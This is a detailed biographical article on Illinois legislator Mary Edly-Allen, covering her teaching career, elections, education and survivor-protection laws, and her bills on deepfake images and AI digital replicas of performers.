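# Mary Edly-Allen: from educator to Illinois state senator

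## Career in education and one term in the Illinois House

Mary Edly-Allen is an American educator and Democratic politician from Libertyville, in Lake County, north of Chicago. She has represented the 31st District in the Illinois Senate since January 2023, and served one term in the Illinois House of Representatives from January 2019 to January 2021. Outside Lake County, she is known mainly for her bills on artificial intelligence. She led the effort to pass a law against harmful deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. She was also chief sponsor of SB 315, the 2026 safety law for companies that build the most capable AI models. When she first ran for office, in 2018, she was teaching in a bilingual elementary classroom. The bills she led in the House covered subjects such as school counselors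 and illegal logging.

### How the Illinois legislature works

The state legislature, the General Assembly, has a House of 118 members and a Senate of 59. Representatives serve two-year terms, and all House seats are up for election at the same time, according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois House of Representatives elections, 2018*. General Assemblies are numbered by two-year period. Edly-Allen served her House term in the 101st, and the 104th covers 2025 and 2026.

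The legislator who leads a bill is its chief sponsor, and others can sign on as co-sponsors. A new bill first goes to the Rules Committee in the House or the Assignments Committee in the Senate, which decides which subject committee will hear it. If the subject committee approves the bill, it goes to the full chamber, which takes its final vote at third reading. The bill then moves to the other chamber, where it needs another chief sponsor and goes through the same stages. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of each chamber, which is 71 votes in the House. A bill that becomes law is called a Public Act, and its number starts with that of the General Assembly, so Public Act 101-0290 is the 290th act of the 101st General Assembly. Bills that miss a deadline go back to Rules or Assignments, and many never leave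 those committees.

### Teaching and community work

Edly-Allen earned a bachelor's degree in education from Northeastern Illinois University in Chicago and later a master's degree in curriculum and instruction, with bilingual certification, from National Louis University. *Teacher Mary Edly-Allen also served in the Illinois State House of Reps*, a profile on Chalkboard Champions, a website about teachers, dates the first degree to 1993 and the second to 2017, the year before her first campaign.

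Edly-Allen described how she became a teacher in *Mary Edly-Allen*, a 2018 candidate questionnaire for the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. At sixteen she won a scholarship to study in Chile for a year, and she said that year showed her why political involvement matters. She minored in Spanish at university. Her mother had gone back to school for a teaching degree, taught fifth grade for many years and become president of a science teachers' association in New Jersey. Edly-Allen wrote that her mother "inspired me to become a teacher and to become a leader."

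Edly-Allen taught in Grayslake, a few miles from Libertyville. She had worked in bilingual education in the public schools there since 2006, mostly with young children of immigrant families, according to The Hometown Project's *Mary Edly-Allen*, a candidate profile from her 2020 campaign. But according to The Hometown Project's *Mary Edly Allen*, a profile for her 2022 Senate race, she had taught and lived in the 31st District for more than 20 years, so she would have started teaching by 2002. The profiles could both be correct if she taught in another role before 2006, but neither profile lists one.

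Much of her volunteer work was also in schools. She was president of a parent-teacher organization and co-founded Foundation46, a nonprofit that raises money for schools without adding to property taxes. The 46 refers to Community Consolidated School District 46, the Grayslake elementary district, where she was also a founding member of the diversity committee. For many years she coached teams for Illinois Science Olympiad, a student science competition. She also sat on its board and co-chaired the regional contest at the College of Lake County.

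Nearly all of this is her own account. Her House-era biography on the Illinois General Assembly website matches Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Mary Edly-Allen* word for word, and Chalkboard Champions reuses several of the same sentences, so the three biographies are closer to one source than to three. There is no particular reason to doubt the degrees or the volunteer posts, but the job dates are less certain. The 2020 campaign profile still listed her as working in the Grayslake schools, although she was calling herself "a former educator" by April 2019.

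### The 2018 election

The 51st House District lay almost wholly in Lake County and included all or parts of Libertyville, Mundelein, Lake Zurich, Long Grove and the Barrington area. Nick Sauer, a Republican, held the seat and at first seemed likely to run unopposed. Ballotpedia's list of candidates for the March 2018 primary, based on official filings from December 2017, includes no Democrat in the 51st. Edly-Allen joined the November ballot later. Sauer then resigned amid accusations that he had posted naked photographs of a former girlfriend online without her knowledge. Helene Miller Walsh, a Republican from the Mundelein area, was appointed to the seat in August, so Edly-Allen faced an incumbent who had been in office for about two months. Neither had run in a general election before.

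"I am not a career politician, I am a teacher," Edly-Allen wrote in the 2018 questionnaire. She gave no single reason for running, but she repeatedly brought up the more than two years that Illinois had gone without a state budget under its Republican governor, Bruce Rauner. She blamed the impasse for cuts to mental health services and support for children with disabilities, and for pushing costs onto towns and counties, which then raised property taxes. By her estimate, about 70 percent of a typical Lake County property tax bill went to education, so she wanted the state to pay a larger share of school costs. She also named environmental protection, abortion rights, gun safety and better treatment for mental illness and addiction. She would not commit to a position on a graduated income tax, which has higher rates for higher incomes, until she had seen a proposal.

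Money was a problem for her until late in the race. At a forum in Barrington on October 6, she said she could not match Miller Walsh's mailers and television advertisements, and she told the newspaper in her questionnaire that she had received nothing yet from the state Democratic Party. But by the time the count ended, her campaign fund held about $1.2 million against $383,414 for Miller Walsh, according to the Daily Herald's *Edly-Allen defeats Miller Walsh in 51st House District*. The newspaper did not name the donors. Her answer about the party may well have been accurate when she wrote it, but it does not describe the campaign at its end.

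On election night Miller Walsh had a strong lead, but it shrank to a single vote, 25,106 to 25,105, when Lake County added its early and mail ballots. Two weeks later the county released its tally of provisional and late-arriving mail ballots, which put Edly-Allen ahead 25,949 to 25,576. The total usually given for her is 25,950, which makes the margin 374 votes out of about 51,500. Statewide, Democrats went from 67 House seats to 74 that year, enough for a three-fifths majority, and six Republican incumbents lost in November.

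### The House term

As a representative, Edly-Allen sat on committees for school curriculum and policies, adoption and child welfare, energy and environment, human services, mental health, state government administration, and special issues. Several of these matched her campaign issues, most obviously the curriculum committee. On February 15, 2019, about five weeks into the term, she filed two bills that became law within six months.

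HB 3652 went through her own curriculum committee. Under existing law, school counselors helped students plan for education after high school. Her bill also required them to discuss every option, including four-year universities, community colleges and vocational schools. The committee approved it 19 to 0, and the House passed it 114 to 0 on April 3. Melinda Bush, whose seat Edly-Allen later won, was its chief sponsor in the Senate, which passed it 59 to 0. The governor signed it on August 9 as Public Act 101-0290, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3652* (2019).

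Edly-Allen argued for the bill on both educational and economic grounds. When it passed the House, she spoke of the role counselors play in helping students explore careers, in Illinois House Democrats' *Edly-Allen Passes First Bill, Strengthens Discussion on Career Opportunities for Students* (2019). Her caucus published her remarks with endorsements from the president of the county's building trades council and a human resources manager at HydraForce, a manufacturer. By August she was emphasizing the labor market. In Illinois House Democrats' *Edly-Allen Measure Promoting Career and Technical Education Options Signed into Law* (2019), she argued that companies in the district were ready to hire at good pay but delayed or dropped plans to expand because they could not find skilled workers, and that many students did not know such jobs existed.

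The law changes what counselors have to discuss, but it doesn't create or fund any courses. Chalkboard Champions credits Edly-Allen with working to restore vocational and technical courses in high schools, which goes well beyond what this law does. The lack of opposition is consistent with how little the law required. Republicans such as Avery Bourne and Margo McDermed co-sponsored it.

HB 3105 had more force. It amended the Wrongful Tree Cutting Act, which lets landowners recover money from anyone who cuts their trees without the right to do so. Damages are usually based on "stumpage," the value of the standing timber. That works reasonably well for a commercial woodlot but poorly for a nature preserve, where the timber may be worth little and the damaged habitat may be expensive to repair. As introduced, the bill required anyone who intentionally cut trees on protected land to pay three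 times the stumpage value plus the cost of remediation. It also added rules for remediation plans and for how courts settle the costs. The House passed it 113 to 0 and the Senate 53 to 0, and the governor signed it on July 19 as Public Act 101-0102, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3105* (2019).

The Natural Land Institute, a conservation group based in Rockford, was among the organizations that had pushed for the change, and Steve Stadelman, a Rockford senator, led the bill in the Senate. Within days of the signing, the institute's director, Kerry Leigh, predicted that the prospect of paying for full restoration would make illegal loggers more careful, in Peoria Public Radio's *New Illinois Law Will Help Nature Preserves Recover From Illegal Logging* (2019). When asked about climate change during her 2022 campaign, in the Daily Herald's *Mary Edly-Allen*, Edly-Allen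 cited the act by its number and pointed out that forests absorb carbon. The law does bear on climate change, but only slightly, because the new penalty covers only protected land.

In the same 2022 answers, she wrote that she was one of eleven first-term legislators who pressed House leaders in 2019 to call a vote on the Reproductive Health Act, which protects abortion rights in Illinois. She wrote that it was not certain the leaders would call one. The act passed that year, but it is hard to judge from her account alone how much the group contributed.

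### The 2020 defeat

Edly-Allen ran for re-election against Chris Bos, a minister from Lake Zurich, during a scandal in her own party. In July 2020 federal prosecutors had implicated Michael Madigan, the Democratic Speaker of the House, in a bribery scheme involving the electric utility Commonwealth Edison. Madigan denied wrongdoing and had not been charged at that point. In its 2020 questionnaire, *Mary Edly-Allen*, the Daily Herald asked whether he should resign and whether she would support him for another term as Speaker. She replied that the allegations had damaged public trust "to the point of no return," and that he should step down if they were true. She did not say whether she would support him for another term. She backed term limits for legislative leaders, an independent approach to drawing district maps, and a ban on legislators lobbying other levels of government. Four years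 later she recalled having "called out corruption in my own party" while in the House. Her 2020 answer partly supports that, although she called for Madigan to step down only if the allegations were true.

She had also come to support the graduated income tax, which was on the November ballot as an amendment to the state constitution. She wrote that it was "not debatable" that the proposed rates would cut taxes for 97 percent of residents.

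Bos won by 33,697 votes to 32,548, or 50.87 percent to 49.13, according to the Illinois State Board of Elections' *Official Canvass* (2020). Edly-Allen carried the small Cook County part of the district by 73 votes but lost the Lake County part by 1,222. She received about 6,600 more votes than in 2018, but turnout was far higher in a presidential year, and Bos received about 8,100 more than Miller Walsh had.

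In the same election, Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in Lake County by more than 80,000 votes, yet the county rejected the tax amendment, with only 45.67 percent in favor. Many voters there evidently supported a Democrat for president but opposed a Democratic tax plan. The county results don't establish whether that cost Edly-Allen her seat. The 51st District held only about a fifth of the county's voters, and Republicans had held the seat until she won it.

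Hancock reported in *Illinois GOP gains 1 seat in House; Dems gain 1 in Senate* that Republicans captured four Democratic House seats that year, including Edly-Allen's. Another was the suburban 45th District, where Diane Pappas, like Edly-Allen, had unseated a Republican in 2018. Democrats defeated three Republican incumbents and kept their majority, 73 to 45.

After her House term, Edly-Allen worked in adult education. In the Daily Herald's *Mary Edly-Allen* for the 2022 Senate race, which she won, she gave her occupation as assistant director of adult education and instructor at Mundelein High School. Her 2018 questionnaire and her House biographies do not mention the job, so she probably took it during or after her House term. In the Daily Herald's 2024 *Mary Edly-Allen*, she described it as part-time. Her official Senate biography, the Illinois General Assembly's *Mary Edly-Allen (D)*,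 still lists her in the job and teaching night classes to people learning English. However, legislative biographies often go years without an update, so this is weak evidence that she holds the job in 2026.

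## Election to the Senate, the 31st District and committee posts

### The district and the 2022 race

The 31st Senate District covers northern and central Lake County, from Volo and Wauconda in the west to Waukegan on Lake Michigan. It also includes at least part of Libertyville, Gurnee, Grayslake, Antioch, Lindenhurst, Lake Villa, the Round Lake communities, Third Lake, Hainesville and Old Mill Creek, according to the Daily Herald's *Edly-Allen edges out Yingling in Democratic primary in 31st state Senate District*. That list is probably incomplete, since the 2024 Republican candidate lived in Winthrop Harbor, in the county's northeastern corner.

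Every Illinois Senate district contains two House districts. The 31st contains the 61st and 62nd, while the 51st, where Edly-Allen lost in 2020, is in a different Senate district. So most of the voters she sought in 2022 were new to her. The seat was open because Melinda Bush, the Democrat who had led Edly-Allen's school counseling bill in the Senate, was retiring.

Edly-Allen won the Democratic primary against Sam Yingling of Grayslake by 8,160 votes to 6,643, or about 55 percent, in the unofficial count with all precincts reporting. Yingling had seemed to have the advantage. He had represented the 62nd House District since 2013, so many primary voters probably already had him as their representative, although new district maps took effect in the year of the primary.

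In November she faced Adam Solano, a Republican from Third Lake who had run unopposed in his primary. She won by 55,678 votes to 53,105, or 51.2 percent to 48.8. It was her third close general election in a row.

### Re-election in 2024

She had to run again after only two years. Illinois senators serve one two-year term and two four-year terms each decade, and the order depends on the district. In the 31st, the two-year term came first. The four-year term she won in 2024 ends in January 2029.

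She ran unopposed in the March 2024 primary. In November, she beat Ashley Jensen, a real estate agent and Benton Township trustee, by 52,654 votes to 37,880, or 58.2 percent to 41.8, according to Ballotpedia's *Ashley Jensen*. The Illinois Community College Trustees Association's *Government Relations and Public Policy Report* (2024) also lists the race as contested. Jensen campaigned for lower property taxes and less state spending, and criticized the SAFE-T Act, the criminal justice law that ended cash bail in Illinois.

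Edly-Allen's winning margin of more than 16 points in 2024 suggests a much safer seat than the 2022 result did. The margin was also about twice Kamala Harris's statewide lead over Donald Trump in the early count. But Jensen may have been a weaker opponent than Solano. Ballotpedia lists no contributions to Jensen's campaign, though its finance data can be incomplete. The size of the swing toward Edly-Allen is also uncertain because one of the vote counts may contain an error. The 2022 totals add up to about 18,000 more votes than the 2024 totals, although more people usually vote in presidential years.

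### Committee posts

In the 104th General Assembly, Edly-Allen chairs one full committee and is vice-chair of another, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Senate Committees*. She also leads a subcommittee listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Mandates*.

| Body | Her post | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Higher Education | Chair | Colleges, universities and student aid |
| Child Welfare | Vice-chair | Foster care and child protection |
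| Mandates (subcommittee) | Sub-chair | Requirements that state law places on schools |
| Education | Member | Public schools, from preschool to grade 12 |
| Consumer Protection | Member | Business practices that affect customers |
| Health and Human Services | Member | Health care and social services |
| Appropriations – Public Safety and Infrastructure | Member | Budgets for policing, prisons and public works |

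The Mandates subcommittee is tiny. Its only other listed member is Meg Loughran Cappel, who chairs the Education Committee.

Her most senior committee post is on Higher Education, which is closer to her later job in adult education than to her years teaching in elementary schools. In 2026 she led SB 3720, which would help students who transfer from a community college to a university get the two-year degree they had nearly finished. Eligible students would receive an associate degree automatically and without a fee once their combined credits reached 60 hours, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Caucus News* (2026). The bill passed the Senate and went to the House Higher Education Committee in late April.

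### SB 1740 and the school mandates

The School Code is the body of Illinois law that governs public schools. Legislators regularly add mandates to it, which require schools to teach a certain subject, train staff in a certain way or file a certain report. Many come without funding. Edly-Allen said 699 mandates had been introduced since 1982.

She filed SB 1740 on February 5, 2025, and drew on her own career to argue for it. She said that "as an educator" she knew "how overly burdensome and duplicative educational mandates can harm schools" already short of time and money. She said the bill would make administration more efficient and give local districts more flexibility, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen addresses unnecessary educational mandates under new measure*.

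As introduced, the bill dropped a rule that student newspapers use recycled newsprint and removed the minimum hours for training on concussions and on domestic and sexual violence. It also went further than the final law on some points. An amendment Edly-Allen filed in February restored the existing rules on state assessments and on when special education plans must cover a student's transition to adult life.

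Second, it created the School Code Mandate Reduction Council to look for larger cuts. The Illinois General Assembly's *School Code Mandate Reduction Council*, the section of the code that sets it up, puts the council's membership at 25 until the end of 2026. The four party leaders in the legislature appoint two legislators each, so the parties have equal numbers. The state superintendent of education appoints the other 17, including three representatives from each of two statewide teachers' organizations and others who represent principals, school boards, administrators and business officials.

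The council had to meet at least four times between October 1, 2025 and September 1, 2026, and to report to the General Assembly by October 1, 2026. The law requires the report to list the mandates the council would eliminate, with the statute behind each, and those it would modify or combine. The council's recommendations take effect only if legislators pass them as new bills. After 2026, the superintendent can reconvene the council with four legislators instead of eight.

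House members disagreed over the membership. The Senate had passed the bill 55 to 0 on April 9, and the House education committee approved it 12 to 0. House members then removed two seats reserved for Chicago, one for its teachers and one for its school district, and gave each of the two statewide teachers' organizations an extra seat. The committee split 8 to 4 over the extra seats. The full House passed the bill 79 to 29, and on May 31 the Senate accepted the House changes 41 to 14, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1740* (2025). The timing suggests that the bill lost votes because of the extra union seats, but they don't explain all of the opposition, since three senators had voted against the bill in committee in February.

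The governor signed the bill on August 15, 2025, as Public Act 104-0391. Because of the late changes, the rules for 2027 onward mistakenly refer to paragraphs 5 through 19 of a membership list that now stops at 17.

Edly-Allen took a seat on the council. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Mandate Reduction Council Members* (2025) also lists Loughran Cappel and Representatives Michelle Mussman and Laura Faver Dias. All four Democratic legislators on the council had sponsored the bill. One of the four Republicans, Senator Seth Lewis, said he would judge each mandate by whether it improved education or kept students safe.

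The direct changes to the code seem to have been modest. Emily Warnecke, chief of staff of the Illinois Association of School Administrators, described them as consolidating and cleaning up some of the code's language in *Legislative Update*, a presentation for the association. Warnecke also sits on the council, which held its first meeting in January 2026.

Miller (2025), in *Question of the day*, asked readers of Capitol Fax, a political news site, to rate the council's chances of eliminating a substantial number of mandates. Most who explained their answers were pessimistic. Some pointed out that legislators kept making exceptions to Illinois's existing law against unfunded mandates. Others argued that every mandate has a group that wants to keep it, while few people care enough about any single one to fight for its repeal. A commenter posting under Edly-Allen's name replied, "I understand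 the cynicism," and promised to follow through on the recommendations.

The readers' second argument is more serious, and Edly-Allen's record illustrates it. The counseling law she led in the House is itself a fairly popular mandate. The council deals only with requirements already in the code. In its *Legislative Priorities*, the Illinois Association of School Boards supports the council's work but also asks for a process to evaluate new curriculum mandates before they become law. Without one, legislators could add requirements as quickly as the council finds old ones to remove.

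### Other education bills

Edly-Allen's page on the Illinois General Assembly website lists her as chief sponsor of 26 Senate bills filed in 2025. Five became law that August, and three of those dealt with education. Besides SB 1740, the education laws were SB 1983 (Public Act 104-0129), which amended the School Code on gifted and talented students, and SB 1928 (Public Act 104-0127), on misconduct surveys in higher education.

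Two bills from 2026 relate more closely to her years as a bilingual teacher. SB 3805 would provide state money for English-learner grants, and SB 3806 deals with the same kind of grant in the School Code. On February 24, both went to the Senate's education appropriations committee, of which she is not a member, and they were still there in early May.

HB 4577 did better and had become law by July 2026, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The bill began in the House, and Edly-Allen led it in the Senate, again citing her experience "as an educator and parent." It defines "play-based learning," "guided play" and "student-initiated play" in state law to give schools and teachers clearer guidance on using play with young children. The definitions alone don't require schools to change much, so their effect will depend on how schools use them.

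### Laws outside education

Much of her other work concerns survivors of violence. SB 1195, which she called Anna's Law, began with an Illinois woman who had a bad experience with police when she reported a sexual assault. Edly-Allen worked with her on the bill and negotiated it with the State Police, the state training board and the associations for sheriffs and police chiefs. The law strengthens training in how to treat people who have been through trauma. According to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Caucus News* (2025), officers must also learn how to spot a conflict of interest, such as a colleague who knows the victim or the accused, and what they can do about it. The bill became law on August 1, 2025, as Public Act 104-0084.

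She returned to the subject a year later with HB 4394, which became law in July 2026. It requires officers to tell survivors of sexual assault or abuse that they may ask for an interviewer of a particular sex or gender. Survivors can therefore make a specific request instead of depending only on officers to apply their Anna's Law training well.

A third bill for survivors, HB 2682, aimed to help victims of domestic violence who apply for cash assistance. Federal rules let states waive some requirements for them, but only an estimated 4 percent of eligible recipients in Illinois got waivers in 2023, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Caucus News* (2025). The bill passed both chambers in May 2025, but the governor vetoed it, and the legislature let the veto stand in October.

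Her other laws cover many subjects. The examples below come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Caucus News* (2023, 2024) and the later caucus pages. "Led" means she was chief sponsor of a bill that began in the Senate, and "carried" means she took a House member's bill through the Senate.

| Year signed | Bill | Her role | What the law does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SB 216 | Led | Requires public guardians to take an hour of training on Alzheimer's and dementia each year |
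| 2023 | HB 2086 | Carried | Lets restaurants and shops fill containers that customers bring |
| 2024 | SB 2788 | Led | Ends the rule that professionals who report child abuse must confirm it in writing within 48 hours |
| 2024 | HB 5431 | Carried | Sets common protections for pregnant prisoners in jails and prisons, including limits on restraints |
| 2025 | SB 1491 | Led | Creates training and certification for therapy dog teams that respond to emergencies |
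| 2025 | HB 2462 | Carried | Lets trained people carry epinephrine and give it to someone having an allergic reaction |

Edly-Allen has co-sponsored many more bills than she has carried. The co-sponsored bills include SB 8, a 2025 law on safe gun storage whose chief sponsor was Senator Laura Ellman. For House bills, her legislative page lists the House chief sponsor whether Edly-Allen carried the bill in the Senate or only co-sponsored it. Counting every law on the page therefore credits her with too much, while counting only those that list her as chief sponsor leaves out House bills she carried in the Senate.

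## First AI bills, 2023 to 2025

Edly-Allen took up AI about a month after she joined the Senate, with a bill for people shown in fake pornographic videos without their consent. Her next AI bills were for performers, whose voices and faces had become easy to copy. She worked with Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, a Democratic representative from Glenview and chief sponsor of the House bills.

### The 2023 deepfake law

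In February 2023 the two legislators filed matching bills, HB 2123 in the House and SB 1392 in the Senate, to create a Digital Forgeries Act. Illinois General Assembly's *SB1392* (2023) would have let a person shown in a forgery sue anyone who knowingly distributed it without consent, made it in order to distribute it, or asked someone else to make it. The person suing would have had to show that the defendant meant to harass, extort or cause harm, or was reckless about the harm.

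The bills also covered political fakes, such as those meant to incite violence. The joint announcement, Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz's *Gong-Gershowitz and Edly-Allen Introduce Legislation Targeting “Deepfakes”* (2023), cited a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering to Russia. Edly-Allen's own statement was about pornography, and she said the targets were "disproportionately women and LGBTQ people."

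HB 2123 was the bill that became law. The House passed it 109 to 0 in March, and Edly-Allen became its chief sponsor in the Senate the next day. In April she filed an amendment that replaced the entire text. It dropped the Digital Forgeries Act and expanded a 2019 Illinois law that lets people sue over real sexual images shared without consent ("revenge porn"). The Senate passed the new version 56 to 0 on May 11. Four members of a House committee opposed the Senate's changes, but the full House accepted them 113 to 0. The governor signed the bill on July 28 as Public Act 103-0294, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2123* (2023), and it took effect on January 1, 2024.

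The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0294* protects people whom a reasonable person could identify in a digitally altered sexual image. They can sue an adult who shares the image, or threatens to, if they suffer harm and the adult knew of or recklessly ignored the possibility that they had not consented. Labeling the image as fake is no defense. A victim who wins can recover actual losses, including for emotional distress, or up to $10,000 from each defendant, whichever is greater. The court can add punitive damages, legal fees and any money the defendant made from sharing the image, and can order the defendant to stop showing it.

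There are exceptions for law enforcement, court cases, medical treatment, reports of misconduct and matters of public concern. But an image doesn't become a matter of public concern just because the victim is a public figure or it comes with a political message, so fakes of politicians aren't exempt on those grounds alone.

The amendment also removed a sentence from the 2019 law that shielded internet services from liability for what other people post. That probably changed little, because federal law already gives them similar protection.

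The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, still opposed the bill after the rewrite. In *Victims of ‘deepfake porn’ and ‘doxing’ could have right to sue* (Schoonover and Adams, 2023), its spokesman, Ed Yohnka, called the bill "markedly improved" but still objected that a court could issue a temporary restraining order blocking publication before deciding whether the publication was illegal. The final text partly meets this objection, since it offers such orders only to "a prevailing plaintiff." But people normally ask for a temporary order before anyone has won, so it is unclear how a court would apply those words. Steve McClure, a Republican senator from Springfield, defended the bill in debate as a protection for privacy, which doesn't answer Yohnka's objection.

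Edly-Allen described deepfake pornography as an old form of abuse carried out with new tools. "This is a way to silence women," she told Schoonover and Adams. In a statement that Illinois Senate Democrats published after the Senate vote, she called deepfakes a means of "gender-based violence." She told the reporters that the bill was a first step and that she hoped to help arrange a legislative hearing on AI later that year. She also told them that new laws would not be enough. "We also need literacy in schools," she said. "How do you tell what's true and not true?"

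### A correction to the law, and the White House order

Edly-Allen's press releases show how she argued for a bill, but only the bill's text and history show what it did. On the day the governor signed HB 2123, the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus announced a right to sue anyone who "knowingly distributes, creates or solicits a digital forgery" in order to harass, extort or harm someone. This described the bill as she and Gong-Gershowitz had introduced it in February. The signed law covers only sexual images, and only people who share them or threaten to. Someone who makes a fake and keeps it private is not liable, and the law would not cover the fake surrender video.

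The text defined a "depicted individual" as someone whose body appears in a private sexual image. But a typical deepfake puts the victim's face on another person's body, so a defendant could have argued that the victim was not the person depicted. The exceptions, such as those for police work and court cases, also mentioned only private images, not altered ones.

That fall, Edly-Allen used SB 382 to fix both problems. Senate President Don Harmon had filed it in February as a shell bill, which makes only a technical change so that an amendment can later replace its text. Edly-Allen took it over in October. Her version covers a person's "face or body," defines a digitally altered sexual image and extends the exceptions to altered images. It passed 57 to 0 in the Senate and 114 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0382* (2023). The governor signed it on December 8, 2023, about three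 weeks before the original law took effect.

Between those two votes, she and Gong-Gershowitz publicly supported President Joe Biden's Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, which covered safety standards, privacy, civil rights, workers and competition. Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, according to the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). The two legislators had visited the White House a few months earlier to discuss online abuse, according to the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus' *Edly-Allen, Gong-Gershowitz support White House plan to provide AI protection*.

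In her statement on the order, Edly-Allen called for a balance between the possibilities of AI and protection against its harms. The harms she named were "exploitation, humiliation and harassment," which were also her reasons for the deepfake law. She did not mention the risks from the most powerful AI models, the subject of SB 315 in 2026.

### Voices and likenesses

In 2024 Edly-Allen turned to legislation about performers. She filed SB 3325 on February 7, a day after Gong-Gershowitz filed HB 4875, which initially had the same provisions. Both bills amended the Right of Publicity Act, a law in force since 1999 that requires written consent to use a person's identity for commercial purposes.

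When she announced SB 3325 in March, she cited "Heart on My Sleeve," a 2023 song that seemed to be by Drake and The Weeknd. A TikTok user had made it with AI trained on their music. TikTok, Spotify and other platforms removed the song within days, after the artists' label, UMG, complained, but his video already had more than 9 million views. The bill would let a label such as UMG sue in state court on behalf of an Illinois artist, according to the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus' *Edly-Allen introduces artist protections from AI*.

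In the same announcement, Edly-Allen warned that deepfakes "can falsely and convincingly portray anyone saying anything." Gong-Gershowitz had used that sentence, and the one after it, word for word in February 2023. So the quotations in these releases are good evidence of Edly-Allen's position, but weaker evidence of her own wording.

SB 3325 passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 7 to 0 but never got a vote in the full Senate. It went back to the Assignments Committee on April 19, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 3325* (2024). HB 4875 had passed the House a day earlier. Edly-Allen became its chief Senate sponsor the day her own bill stalled, so she probably switched to the version that was further along.

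### HB 4875 and its exceptions

HB 4875 bans people from knowingly distributing a recording or video that they know contains an unauthorized "digital replica." A digital replica is a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice, image or likeness, in a work in which that person did not perform, that is convincing enough for a reasonable person to mistake it for the real one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* applies to everyone, although Edly-Allen and Gong-Gershowitz presented the bill as a protection for artists. The person imitated can sue, as can anyone who has acquired the person's rights in writing or holds them after the person's death.

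A company that has an exclusive contract with a recording artist can also sue. As introduced, the bill would have let these companies both "exercise" and enforce the artist's rights, but Gong-Gershowitz removed "exercise" in March. A label can still go to court over a copied voice, but the change was presumably meant to keep it from using the law to license the artist's voice.

The law has several exceptions:

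- news, public affairs and sports coverage, and any political campaign
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- works of political, educational or news value, unless they give the false impression of being an authentic recording
- documentaries, docudramas and biographical works, with a similar condition
- advertising for any of these uses

The exception for political campaigns is surprisingly wide, given that fake statements by politicians were one of the original reasons for the 2023 bills. A faked speech by a candidate could fall outside both laws. In 2025 Edly-Allen co-sponsored SB 150, Senator Steve Stadelman's bill on disclosing AI use in election advertising, but it stalled that April.

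Companies that only store or transmit material are also protected if they don't know a replica is unauthorized, or if they act quickly to remove it once they know. Broadband and phone companies are liable only for replicas they create themselves.

The Senate added many of these limits after the House first passed the bill by 79 to 24. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Roll Call, House Bill 4875* (2024) lists the Republicans Blaine Wilhour and Patrick Windhorst among the opponents. The roll call doesn't record members' reasons, but the changes that followed suggest concerns about free speech and the number of companies that could be sued.

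Edly-Allen's first successful amendment added exceptions for news, satire and other kinds of expression, but three members of the Senate Judiciary Committee still voted against the bill. A week later the committee voted 9 to 0 for another amendment, in which she rewrote several definitions, so the exceptions can't be the whole reason the opposition ended. The Senate passed the bill 58 to 0 and the House accepted the changes 112 to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4875* (2024). Most of the 24 representatives who had opposed the bill must therefore have changed their votes.

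After the Senate vote, Edly-Allen thanked the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, and two technology industry groups, TechNet and the Software Alliance, for their work on the bill. "Guardrails are necessary to protect artists and the general public," she said in the statement from the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus. The groups' members make docudramas or run online services, so they had clear reasons to want the exceptions and the protection for hosts, though her thanks don't show who asked for which change.

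The music industry pushed for the bill. The Recording Academy, which represents music professionals, helped draft the original text, and two board members of its Chicago chapter testified for the bill, according to Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz's *Gong-Gershowitz Led Measure to Protect Creative Workers* (2024). The governor signed it on August 9, 2024, and it took effect at the start of 2025. It was the second state law of its kind, according to IPWatchdog's *Illinois Becomes Second State to Ban Unauthorized Digital Replicas* (2024).

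### HB 4762 and replica contracts

On the same day, the governor signed HB 4762, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. It deals with employers and studios that use a vague contract to get permission to copy someone, while HB 4875 deals mostly with outsiders who copy people without permission. For example, an actor might sign a standard agreement and later find that it lets the studio use a computer-made copy for scenes the actor expected to perform.

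The act makes such a clause unenforceable if three conditions hold, which Plural Policy's *HB 4762* (2024) summarizes. The first two are that the clause allows a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, and that it does not properly describe the intended uses. The third concerns whether a lawyer or union represented the person in the negotiations. The act covers anyone who provides personal or professional services, not only musicians. It gives them a way out of a bad clause, whereas HB 4875 provides a right to sue.

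Edly-Allen was chief Senate sponsor of HB4762. Her amendment relaxed the test for a valid clause by requiring a "reasonably specific description" of the proposed uses, whereas the House version would have required a contract to "clearly define and detail all" of them. The bill passed the Senate 55 to 0 and the House, in its final vote, 115 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL HB4762* (2024).

News reports and press releases often described the act as stricter than it is. Tong, Webster and Prakash reported in Northwestern University's student newspaper that the act requires artists to have representation in negotiations, and Edly-Allen's caucus later described it similarly. But a clause is unenforceable only if it meets all of the act's conditions, so an artist without a lawyer can still be bound by a replica clause that describes the uses specifically enough.

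### Two bills in 2025

HB 3178 revised the contract law a year later. It clarified when a replica agreement is unenforceable and limited the act's effect to the replica clause, so the rest of a contract can stand. Edly-Allen said the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association had both approved the wording, according to the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus' *Edly-Allen advances measure to protect artists from AI*. Their agreement is a reasonable sign that the changes were workable, since the two groups represent opposite sides of these contracts. Gong-Gershowitz said the bill would also align the act with newer standards in other states.

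The bill became Public Act 104-0282 on August 15, 2025. Gong-Gershowitz was its chief sponsor, according to Edly-Allen's page on the Illinois General Assembly website. Edly-Allen, who did not originate the bill, took it through the Senate Judiciary Committee and was very likely its chief Senate sponsor, as she had been for the 2024 act.

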